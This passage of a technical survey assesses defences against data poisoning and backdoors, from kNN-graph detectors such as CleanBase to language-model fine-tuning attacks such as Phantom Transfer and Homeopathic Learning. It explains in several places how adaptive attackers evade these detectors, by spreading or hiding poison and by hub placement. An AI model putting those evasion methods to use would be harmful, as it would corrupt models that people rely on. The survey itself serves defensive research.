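On average, the mutual rule removes about a fifth of the false alarms but doubles the misses, so Jin and colleagues prefer the union rule. But against GASLITEing, an attack that optimises passages to match many questions at once, the mutual rule cut false alarms by two thirds and missed nothing.

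In the first row, the mutual rule missed exactly 20.0% of the identical documents on four of the six collections, although five identical documents should all list one another when k is 10. The way the neighbour search handles ties may be the cause, in which case part of the mutual rule's disadvantage is unrelated to the rule itself.

The attack in the third row, a version of PoisonedRAG, doesn't depend on shared wording. It adjusts the opening of each document separately to match the question. Nothing keeps the documents similar to one another, and CleanBase missed about a third of them.

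### The choice of encoder and k

The encoder matters more than the edge rule. On NQ, CleanBase with Contriever-msmarco missed 9.6% of the PoisonedRAG documents that begin with the question. It missed 41.6% with the original Contriever and 92.6% with ANCE, another search encoder. The FPR stayed between 0.6% and 2.6%, so a defender without known malicious documents would have had no warning that ANCE was failing. On FiQA, the original Contriever missed nothing, so it is hard to pick the best encoder in advance.

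Jin and colleagues also tried values of k from 5 to 100 on FiQA. As k rose, CleanBase missed fewer malicious documents and flagged more clean ones. They explain that a larger k lets in more edges of both kinds. But five documents about one question already fit in one another's lists when k is 5. A larger k also adds more distant neighbours, which reduces μ and lowers the threshold, and this is probably part of the reason.

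### Attackers who know about CleanBase

An attacker can make the malicious documents less similar or use fewer of them. Jin and colleagues first had a language model reword the documents for each question to differ from one another as much as possible. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the retriever and CleanBase's encoder, and optimised the documents to stay close to the question but far from one another. The table gives averages over the six collections.

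| | Reworded by a language model | Optimised with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original attack, no defence | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Success of the adapted attack, no defence | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Malicious documents that CleanBase missed | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| Success of the adapted attack against CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |

CleanBase still helped against rewording but did almost nothing against the optimised documents. Jin and colleagues point out that adapting the attack to evade detection makes it weaker even without a defence. The loss is modest, since the success rate of the attacker with full knowledge falls by about 11 percentage points but remains above a third.

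An attacker can evade CleanBase more easily by using fewer documents, because one or two can't form a triangle. On FiQA, cutting the number of poisoned documents per question from five to two lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 29% with no defence, and CleanBase didn't lower it further.

### Training samples that influence one another

Three defences apply the same grouping assumption to training data, though none looks for cliques in a kNN graph. The oldest connects samples by their effect on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) reason in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* that poisoned samples all teach the model the same link between trigger and label, so removing one should change the model's prediction on another more than it would for two clean samples.

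Retraining the model without each sample in turn would be far too slow, so they approximate the influence of sample a on sample b as

I(a, b) = −∇F(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(a)

where L(a) is the loss on a, F(b) is the model's score for b's label, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's weights. Each edge of the graph carries the average of the influences in the two directions.

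The defence then searches for the subgraph with the highest average edge weight. Without a set size, this would be the two samples joined by the strongest edge, so the defender has to specify how many samples are poisoned. Finding the best subgraph of a given size is NP-hard. Sun and colleagues approximate it either by adding one sample at a time or, with better results, by repeatedly merging small groups.

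The next table shows attack success after each defence deleted 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned and the model was retrained. The poisoning rate was 5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the film reviews.

| Data and trigger | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pixel pattern | 93.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, mixture of two images | 93.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 34.7% |
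| CIFAR-10, different trigger for each image | 93.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 57.2% |
| Film reviews, rare word | 98.6% | 24.9% | 25.4% | 4.5% |
| Film reviews, sentence structure | 97.7% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 14.6% |

The two older methods, which use representations, nearly failed against the subtler triggers. Influence still picked out many of the poisoned samples, presumably because it depends more on how they change the model than on how close their vectors are. But the attack worked 57.2% of the time after filtering, which is still dangerous.

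Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes too long on large datasets, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of samples if the poisoned share stays fixed. With 250 poisoned samples in a million, influences would first have to be computed for about 500 billion pairs, and the search would then need on the order of 250 trillion steps.

### Unusually short distances

Beta Poisoning is an indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers. It combines several images from one class into a weighted sum, adjusts the weights until the sum lies where that class is densest, and labels the sum as the other class. Repeating this produces poisoned samples that lie close to the class mean and therefore to one another.

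In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) measure each sample's average distance to its nearest neighbours, setting the number of neighbours to 10% of the dataset size. They flag samples whose average is below a cut-off. This is the opposite of the rule in the CLIP study, which flags samples in sparse neighbourhoods.

In tests on two-class problems with a poisoning rate of 20%, the method found every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones, both for the digits 4 and 6 from MNIST and for airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it found 96.6% of the poisoned samples, again with no false alarms.

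These results are close to a best case. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy, but a defender can't do this without knowing which samples are poisoned. A lower cut-off missed poisoned samples, and a higher one flagged clean samples. At a 20% poisoning rate, there are also enough poisoned samples to fill each other's neighbour lists, and Gulciftci and Gursoy report no results for lower rates.

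Density may not have been necessary. A simpler rule that flagged samples labelled as one class but close to the other class's mean also scored perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poison in these tests was both tightly grouped and wrongly labelled, so the results don't show how well density would work if the labels looked right.

### Clusters of responses

A backdoor often has to make a language model produce a particular output, so poisoned training responses may be similar even when their prompts differ. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for clusters among the responses. In their example, unrelated translations all end with "Get out of my way!"

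A small reference model first responds to every prompt. The method then splits each training response into sentences and treats the response as suspicious if any sentence shares too few word pairs with the reference model's output. It represents each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to rarer words, and divides these responses into up to ten clusters. It treats the cluster with the largest average distance from its centre as clean and flags all the others.

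Chen and colleagues tested two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, using rare words, combinations of interjections or a sentence structure as triggers. The poisoning rates ranged from 1% to 5%. In the main tests, the method found 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 0.0%. After fine-tuning on the filtered data, attack success fell from 80–99% to zero.

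Clustering alone was much less reliable when poison was rare. In samples of 10,000 translations with interjections as the trigger, it found 97.8% of the poison when 5% of the data was poisoned, but 33.1% when 2% was poisoned. At 1%, it found 67.8% but also flagged 23.5% of the clean data.

The first step helps by making the poison less rare. At the 1% rate, it marked all of the poison and 14.7% of the clean data as suspicious, so about 6% of the suspicious samples were poisoned. The full method then found 98.7% of the interjection poison with no false alarms, but only 65.4% of the rare-word poison at the same rate.

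It can also find clusters in clean data, where it flagged 0.04% and 4.7% of the two translation datasets and 9.4% of the question-answering dataset. The last figure matters most to a defender who doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing responses with a reference model is also harder for open-ended tasks, where two good answers can share few words.

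### Harmless dense groups

Web data contains many dense groups that no attacker planted. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a training corpus from twelve years of web crawls, removed exact copies and pages with nearly identical wording, and studied the repetition that remained. Some groups came from templates, such as pages that calculate tax for different places or salaries for different US states. A single group could contain hundreds of thousands of documents, up to 99.96% of them duplicates. Other groups came from crawling the same page at different times.

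Size doesn't distinguish these groups from an attack either. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an openly documented language model, the smallest near-duplicate clusters are typically versions of a page that differ slightly in format or wording. A clique detector could easily mistake three or four such pages for a planted group. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents tend to come from mass replication.

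Documents can also be close because they cover the same specialised subject. Li and colleagues warn that technical texts share so much vocabulary that a fixed similarity cut-off can delete valuable ones. In the similarity range from 0.99 to 1.00, deleting on a single match had an FPR of 37.5%. Requiring several matches reduced this to 28.0%. CleanBase's triangles also require more than one match, and the comparison suggests that this only partly reduces false positives.

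Texts on a single subject can form extremely dense groups. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trains a language model for manufacturing, removed documents with similar wording and then documents with similar meaning, cutting its manufacturing texts by about 80%. Some of the removed texts were ordinary copies, so the figure doesn't measure topical density alone. Still, a detector that treated every close group as an attack would be useless on such data.

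CleanBase adjusts its threshold to the collection, which addresses another problem that Li and colleagues found: the same similarity score means different things under different encoders. However, it doesn't distinguish templates from attacks. It also keeps the strongest edges in any collection, so it can flag harmless groups even when there is no attacker.

A defender could first remove duplicates, keeping one document from each group. This would lead to fewer false alarms and reduce a set of near-identical malicious documents to one, even if nobody recognised them as malicious. But partial deduplication could cut a malicious group from five documents to two, too few for CleanBase to detect. Deduplication is also hard to complete. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that the rate of near-duplicates in a deduplicated corpus rises as the corpus grows, at first predictably and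 then exponentially.

### Poison that doesn't form a dense group

Some attacks, such as a single flipped label or a convex polytope attack whose poisoned images are far apart, leave no dense group. In others, the poisoned samples form a dense group only under some vectors. Poisoned responses that share one sentence are easy to cluster, but an attacker who wants a model to give biased answers could word each one differently. Their vectors might then reflect their subjects more than their bias. The influence graph could still connect them if the model learned the same association from all of them, but that method is too slow for a large corpus.

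CleanBase might or might not catch the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, because they all ended in gibberish but had different openings. If the encoder's embeddings reflect the gibberish, the documents might be close together, and 250 would be more than enough to form triangles. If the embeddings mainly reflect the opening text, the documents would be scattered across the corpus and CleanBase would miss them all.

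## When the attacker knows the score

CleanBase failed almost completely against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the detector and chooses the poison to evade it. Such an attacker also defeated the random-walk detector that Lai and colleagues studied. Most other tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, so their results probably overstate how well detectors would work against an adaptive attacker.

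### Five detectors and 3% poison

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested data sanitisation, which means deleting anomalous samples before training. Their work is older and used simple models, mainly linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary.

The attacker could add up to 3% more samples, choosing both their content and their labels, and wanted to raise the classifier's overall error. Koh and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who sees the clean training data and the test set and knows how the defender trains. The defender uses one of five scores, and the attacker has to get past all of them:

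- distance from the class centre
- distance from the class centre along the line that joins the two centres
- training loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from a low-dimensional subspace that fits most of the data
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The defender computes the score on the clean and poisoned samples together, deletes the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains on the rest. This removes more samples than the attacker added. The table gives the test error with whichever of the five detectors limited the damage most.

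| Data | Clean training samples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | hardly changed |

The attack did much more damage to the text classifiers than to the image classifiers. Koh and colleagues suspect this is because the text data have more dimensions and the classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open. Of the four datasets, Dogfish is the most like a modern detector's input, since its samples are vectors from a neural network.

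Koh and colleagues tried several existing attacks, and none got past the defences. Anyone who tested only those attacks would have concluded that sanitisation works.

### Why the poison did not look isolated

The isolation assumption failed because Koh and colleagues' attacks concentrated the poisoned samples in a few places, so each had others close by. In the Enron data, 3% is about 124 emails, far more than enough to fill a list of five neighbours. A larger k might have exposed the groups, as it did for the CLIP detector, but Koh and colleagues tested only k = 5.

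Concentrated poison also distorts two of the other scores. A model tends to fit many samples in one place better than a single stray, so the training loss on the poisoned samples falls. The subspace that fits most of the data is also more likely to include them. In the tests of one of the three attacks, the attack would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and subspace scores.

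The two scores based on class centres are harder to mislead this way, because 3% of the data can't move a centre very far. The attacker got around these scores by keeping the poison within the permitted distance. The distance limits still helped, because without them an attacker could change the model arbitrarily.

Koh and colleagues prove that grouping the poisoned samples need not weaken an attack on two-class support vector machines or logistic regression. If a set of poisoned samples can produce a certain model, the same number of samples at just two locations can produce it too. The proof assumes that the region the detector permits for each class is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

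A detector that looks for dense groups might have caught this poison, but none of the five looked for them. An attacker who expected such a detector could spread the samples out again, because the theorem shows only that two locations are enough. Using both kinds of detector would make both tactics harder. In one comparison on Enron, a simpler version of the attack, which did not concentrate its samples and lacked other improvements, never raised the error above 10%.

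The attacks also mostly worked when the attacker was wrong about how the defender trained the classifier. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the training-loss score became much more effective, but the other four scores still failed.

Koh and colleagues' methods rely on finding the single best setting of the model's weights, which is possible for linear classifiers but usually not for neural networks. The researchers did not test whether the attacks also work on them. The poisoned emails were only word counts, so a person reading them might have noticed that they made no sense.

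### Poison that mixes with clean data

Detectors for neural networks usually rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in the trained network's representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this assumption held for six earlier backdoor attacks, then designed two attacks for which it mostly did not hold.

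The new attacks weaken the link between trigger and label that normally separates the vectors of poisoned pictures from those of clean ones. The network has to combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary content, so the two sets of vectors stay closer together. The attacker controls only some of the training data and cannot influence the training itself.

Qi and colleagues tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two later methods from the same family, SCAn and SPECTRE. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned pictures carrying the attacker's label. One of the new attacks uses a faint overlay as its trigger and the other uses small patches.

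| Detector | Poison removed, six earlier attacks | Poison removed, new overlay | Poison removed, new patches | Attack success after filtering, new overlay | Attack success after filtering, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0–100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
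| SCAn | 0.0–100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison from every earlier attack while deleting only about 0.2% of the clean pictures, but it was almost useless against the new attacks. Spectral signatures did slightly better, though it deleted 4.5% of the clean pictures. Deleting pictures at random at that rate would have removed about 4.5% of the poison.

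Reducing the amount of poison was not enough alone to cause this failure. When Qi and colleagues used only 50 poisoned pictures in an ordinary overlay attack, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. However, the new attacks became much easier to detect with about 1,000 poisoned pictures.

The attacker also gives up some effectiveness. Without a defence, the ordinary overlay attack worked 89.0% of the time, against 76.5% for the new version. Qi and colleagues still found some separation between poisoned and clean pictures when they fitted a boundary using labels for which were poisoned. A defender doesn't have those labels, but one with a few confirmed poisoned samples might be able to use the remaining difference.

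None of the four detectors uses a kNN graph, so the percentages don't apply directly to graph scores. But if poisoned pictures are spread among clean pictures of the target class, they are neither isolated nor tightly grouped, and their neighbours carry the same label. All three assumptions about where poison sits could then fail at once. An outside encoder might place the poisoned pictures near pictures with different labels, because most of them really belong to other classes, but Qi and colleagues did not test this.

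*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoors without assumptions is an ill-defined task, and describes latent separability as one of several assumptions a defender could make. Other defenders assume, for example, that the trigger is small or that the backdoor affects the model's behaviour in a particular way. Changing the assumption can therefore stop a known attack, but the next attacker can try to violate the new assumption.

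### Looking for isolation in gradients

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) accept that an attacker can defeat filters in representation space by placing poisoned samples near one another. EPIC, their defence against clean-label poisoning, instead looks for samples with isolated gradients. A sample's gradient describes how it would change the network's weights.

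To make the network misclassify a target image, a poisoned image has to change the weights in much the same way as the target would if it carried the attacker's label. The attacker can alter each image only slightly, so not every poisoned image has this effect. In an experiment with 500 poisoned images, Yang and colleagues found that only 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the defender trained the network from scratch. When the defender trained only the last layer of an existing network, the share was about 90%.

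According to Yang and colleagues, the gradients of these effective images move away from those of their own class early in training. The images started out different from one another, so their gradients also differ from one another for a while. EPIC repeatedly chooses a set of central samples in each class, assigns every other sample to the nearest one, and drops any central sample with no others assigned to it.

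Yang and colleagues report that EPIC made several existing attacks ineffective, including the dog-and-fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues, with only a slight loss of accuracy. They assume the attacker knows the defence, but the main attacks they name predate it, so success against them is weaker evidence than success against an attack designed to evade EPIC.

The argument also depends on the attacker making small changes to varied images. Near-identical samples with the same label have near-identical gradients, so an attacker who could insert them might avoid isolation here too. EPIC also doesn't address the attacks from Qi and colleagues, which mix poisoned and clean representations without keeping every label correct.

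### A vote that tolerates some poison

A defender can also guarantee that a limited amount of poison won't change a prediction, without trying to find the poison. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a classifier that takes a majority vote among a new sample's k nearest training samples.

If an attacker inserts e samples, they can displace at most e of the k neighbours. In the worst case, each one replaces a vote for the leading label with a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction is safe as long as

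e ≤ ⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The limit can be one higher if the rule for breaking ties favours the leading label. The same reasoning covers an attacker who deletes or alters samples.

With k = 11 and a vote of 9 to 2, the formula gives ⌈7/2⌉ − 1 = 3:

| Insertions that displace majority votes | Original label | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
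| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

Three insertions cannot change the prediction, wherever the attacker puts them, but a fourth can reverse it. The attacker may need more than four, because each inserted sample pushes out the furthest of the eleven neighbours. If the two minority votes come from the two furthest neighbours, the first two insertions only replace those votes, and the reversal takes six.

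A real defender sees the data only after any poisoning, but the bound also applies when she starts from data that may be poisoned. If she finds a vote of 9 to 2 and no more than three samples are poisoned, the clean data would have given the same prediction. She still has to assume a maximum number of poisoned samples. To tolerate 250, she would need a lead of at least 501 votes, and so a k of at least 501, unless ties are resolved in favour of the predicted class.

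Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 in their main tests, so a unanimous vote could withstand 2,499 poisoned samples. A larger k makes the classifier less accurate when there is no attack, but its accuracy falls more slowly as the number of poisoned samples grows.

Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test samples for which the prediction is both correct and guaranteed. With 1,000 poisoned samples on MNIST, a nearest-neighbour variant that counts all training samples within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation. Those two methods take a vote among classifiers trained on different parts of the data. One poisoned sample can corrupt several of these classifiers, but it can corrupt only one vote among nearest neighbours.

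### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee protects a prediction without identifying any poisoned sample. After three insertions, the vote is 6 to 5 and the prediction is still right, but nothing distinguishes the three poisoned samples from the two clean ones that also voted for the other label, so all five stay in the dataset. The guarantee would not cover the predictions of a neural network trained on that dataset.

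If nine of a clean training sample's eleven neighbours share its label, an attacker who inserts three samples can't make a filter such as Deep k-NN delete it. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will delete a poisoned sample, because the attacker chooses where that sample goes and can give it neighbours that share its label.

The guarantee also requires a representation that the poison did not affect, because the proof assumes that inserting a sample leaves the distances between all the others unchanged. If the defender trains the encoder on the poisoned data, a single poisoned sample can slightly move every vector, and more than one neighbour may change. The limit of e displaced neighbours then no longer holds.

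For this reason, Jia and colleagues used image features computed by a fixed formula in their main tests instead of a pretrained encoder. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they used CLIP's image vectors and assumed that nobody had poisoned CLIP. The CLIP vectors raised certified accuracy by 43.0% with 500 poisoned samples, so a defender has a strong incentive to use a good encoder, even though the guarantee then depends on that encoder being unpoisoned.

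### One sample in many neighbour lists

The limit of e applies to each neighbour list separately. It doesn't limit how many lists an inserted sample can enter, and a graph-wide score such as PPR depends on all the lists.

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, draw a ball around each sample whose prediction the attacker wants to change. New training samples must fall inside that ball to change the prediction, so a sample placed where many balls overlap can affect many predictions. Finding the best location is NP-hard even when k is 1 and the attacker inserts only one sample, but approximate searches were good enough in practice to make the classifier vulnerable.

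High-dimensional data can make the overlap extreme. Suppose 100 clean samples lie at distance 1 from the origin, each along a different axis, so that any two are about 1.41 apart. A sample inserted at the origin is at distance 1 from all of them, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of every clean sample.

With k = 10, this changes only one vote in each list, which fits the guarantee. But it changes all 100 lists. Suppose a PPR walk on the directed graph starts from clean seeds, with equal edge weights and α = 0.15. Every clean sample now sends a tenth of its outgoing probability to the inserted sample, whose score p satisfies

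p = 0.85 × 0.1 × (1 − p)

so p is about 0.078. The clean samples average 0.009. The inserted sample is therefore about 8.5 times as trusted as the average clean one, whichever clean samples are the seeds. With 10,000 clean samples arranged in the same way, its score would still be 0.078, while their average would fall to 0.00009.

Real representations are less extreme than this example, where an in-degree of 100 would be easy to notice. But clean data have hubs too, so a high in-degree alone doesn't prove that a sample is poisoned. A mutual graph would limit the inserted sample to ten edges, but the sample would still take a place in all 100 neighbour lists and could break mutual edges between clean samples by pushing one out of the other's list.

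Epasto and colleagues' bounds on how much one edge change can alter PPR don't solve the problem. Even if a defender could add these bounds together, nine edge changes, none of them at the seed, would be enough to make the total meaningless when each sample has at least ten neighbours.

Reducing the number of dimensions may help. On MNIST, Vartanian and colleagues found that it cut the attacker's average effectiveness by up to 26% while raising prediction error by less than 1%. However, they tested it on a nearest-neighbour classifier, not on PageRank.

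Jia and colleagues had a related difficulty in guaranteeing several predictions together. They managed it for the fixed-radius classifier but not for k nearest neighbours, because the neighbour lists of different test samples interact in complicated ways. With a fixed radius, an inserted sample never pushes out an existing neighbour, so a graph that joined samples this way would keep all its edges between clean samples. But the inserted sample could gain an edge to every sample within the radius, so e alone would not limit its effect on a random walk.

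## Fine-tuning data for language models

An adaptive attacker moves poisoned samples to evade a particular score. With some fine-tuning data for language models, the attacker may not need to do this, because the poisoned samples already look like the clean ones.

### Ordinary answers that change a model's preferences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on short answers to everyday requests. One poisoned answer defines an API as "A software intermediary." The attacker's chosen target was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The answers avoid open references to the target, yet the trained models came to favour it.

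To measure this, the researchers asked each model about 50 versions of a request such as "Name your favorite religion" and counted how often it named the target. Over 32 training runs, covering four models and all four targets, the models named the target 51% of the time on average. After training on clean answers in the same concise style, they named it 0.25% of the time.

Text-based filters caught few of the poisoned samples. GPT-5.1-mini, given a full description of the attack and its target, flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of them. Some of the flagged samples had a faint link to the target. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, for instance, it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of a liquid. Without the description, it flagged at most 1.2% of any poisoned dataset, but 7.8% of a clean one.

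Draganov and colleagues also had GPT-5.1-mini reword every answer. The attack then succeeded 36% of the time on average, compared with 56% after a random tenth of the data was deleted. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on exact wording, and a method that clusters responses by shared phrases would find little.

### Four detectors on sentence embeddings

Draganov and colleagues tested four detectors that use vectors: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. An outside sentence encoder turned each prompt and its answer into a single vector. They also tested a fifth filter, a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and poisoned data.

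The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on what each filter left.

| Target | No filter | Random deletion of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
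| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

None of the four detectors stopped the attack on any target. Averaged over the targets, the attack's success rate ranged from 50% after activation clustering to 63% after spectral signatures, compared with 60% after random deletion. Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten points between two of them. Activation clustering did better than random deletion on all four targets. This may be a real effect, but activation clustering could also have deleted more data. Draganov and colleagues don't report how many samples each of the four removed.

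### Why a fully poisoned dataset is a poor test

*Phantom Transfer* uses entirely poisoned datasets unless it states otherwise, and it gives no other mixture for these tests. If the datasets were entirely poisoned, the detectors had no clean majority to compare samples with. Isolation forest could find only the most unusual poisoned samples, activation clustering could only separate poisoned samples from one another, and the data left after any deletion would still be entirely poisoned.

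The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Deleting half of a fully poisoned dataset leaves that share unchanged, so the attack would probably survive even if the detector had correctly identified every sample it deleted. The test shows that these filters would not protect a defender whose whole dataset is poisoned, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could find poison in a mostly clean one.

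Draganov and colleagues had a better dataset, a mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean samples that they made for a version of the attack with a trigger. They tested only two defences on it, the informed GPT-5.1-mini filter and rewording, and neither stopped the attack.

The researchers checked their text filters on older attacks, mostly with success, but they report no such check for the four vector-based detectors. They also did not test any score based on a kNN graph, including PPR, so these results don't show whether graph scores would do any better.

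### What the trained classifier could tell apart

The classifier gives more direct evidence about whether poisoned samples look different from clean ones, because its training data included both. It sorted samples into five classes, one clean and one for each target, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper reports its accuracy as roughly 30% in the main text and 40% in the appendix.

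Both figures are low for a model trained on examples of the same attacks it had to detect. But accuracy over five classes makes the poison seem harder to detect than it was, because it counts a pro-Reagan sample classified as pro-Stalin as an error, even though a filter would correctly delete that sample.

The appendix also gives an F1 score for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the classifier's flags that are correct and the share of the class that it finds, so it is high only when both are high. The score was 0.60 for Stalin, 0.42 for the United Kingdom, 0.38 for clean samples, 0.35 for Reagan and 0.26 for Catholicism.

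Filtering stopped the attack completely for Stalin, the target with the highest F1. The amount of remaining data doesn't explain this, since 9,346 samples were left for Stalin and only 4,266 for the United Kingdom, where the attack still worked 36% of the time. So a model can learn to distinguish at least some of this poison from clean data, but a real defender would rarely have labelled examples of the right attack to train it on.

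### Poison with no distinctive position

The prompts in the clean and poisoned datasets came from the same collection, and many of the answers are only a few words long. An outside encoder's vector for a prompt and its answer therefore probably reflects mainly the prompt. In a mix of the two datasets, a poisoned answer to a question about atoms would lie among clean answers to questions about atoms.

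If the vectors of poisoned and clean samples followed exactly the same distribution, swapping which samples were poisoned would make no difference to the graph. Any score computed from the graph would therefore have an AUC of 0.5 on average. This applies to in-degree, distance to the k-th neighbour, clique membership and PageRank, whatever the values of k and α.

Seeds don't help either. If 1% of 10,000 samples are poisoned and k is 20, a confirmed poisoned sample would average 0.2 poisoned neighbours, the same as a clean sample. A PPR walk from the poisoned seed would therefore assign suspicion almost entirely to clean data. SEEP's automatically chosen seeds would fail for the same reason, even if all of them were poisoned.

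Deleting samples by such a score is the same as deleting them at random. Random deletion eventually works against an attack that depends on the number of poisoned samples, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but cutting 250 poisoned documents to 100 would mean losing 60% of the corpus. It doesn't help against an attack that depends on the poisoned share, because it leaves that share roughly unchanged.

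Filtering with a weak signal helps only a little. Suppose 10% of a dataset is poisoned, and a score flags 60% of the poisoned samples and 40% of the clean ones. Deleting every flagged sample would remove 42% of the data and reduce the poisoned share from 10% to 6.9%.

The classifier's results suggest that Phantom Transfer falls somewhat short of the extreme case, at least for a model that has seen labelled examples. Whether a kNN graph could detect the same differences is unknown. A graph built from the fine-tuned model's own vectors might work better than one built from an outside encoder's, as it did with some image backdoors, but Draganov and colleagues did not test this.

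### Poisoned contributions from ordinary users

Companies often fine-tune models on conversations that the public has contributed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes a few poisoned records to make the trained model reveal questions that other users contributed. The attacker sees only the trained model's text output. The poisoned records look harmless and cover the same subjects as the rest of the data, such as mathematics.

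Fifty poisoned pairs of instructions and responses more than tripled the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word, from 2.38% to 8.84% for one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% for another.

In the standard set-up, about 2% of the records (100 of 5,140) were poisoned, which makes it a more realistic test of detection than a fully poisoned dataset. Furukawa and Oprea tried several anomaly detectors and data filters. The best, CVDD, reached an F1 of 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned records. CVDD learns what typical text in a collection looks like and flags text that doesn't fit.

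If 100 records are poisoned and a detector flags exactly 100, an F1 of 0.378 means it catches about 38 poisoned records, misses 62 and wrongly flags 62 clean ones. Choosing 100 records at random would catch about two. This poison therefore had some distinguishing features, but too few for a filter to remove most of it.

The 62 missed records would matter more than the 62 false alarms, because 50 poisoned pairs tripled the leakage in the experiments above.

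### Clean data can activate a backdoor

All these tests treat each sample as poisoned or clean regardless of what else is in the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a poisoned sample's effect can depend on the clean samples around it. Poisoned examples that had almost no effect by themselves planted a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

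In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, with no German in them. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the lists were mixed with 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. With a second model, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

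The table gives this result and two others. In each case, the rates are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Trained behaviour | Poisoned examples | Rate without matching clean data | Clean examples added | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Classifying other digits as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

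The last row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect isn't specific to language models. The effect also appeared with a harmful behaviour, though less strongly. When 20% of a dataset of 970 examples was poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 6.7% when the whole dataset was poisoned.

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Clarke and colleagues trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, and the model still never answered in German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data raised the rate of German answers to at most 4.0%. The second model, however, learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, with a rate of 74.0% in one run.

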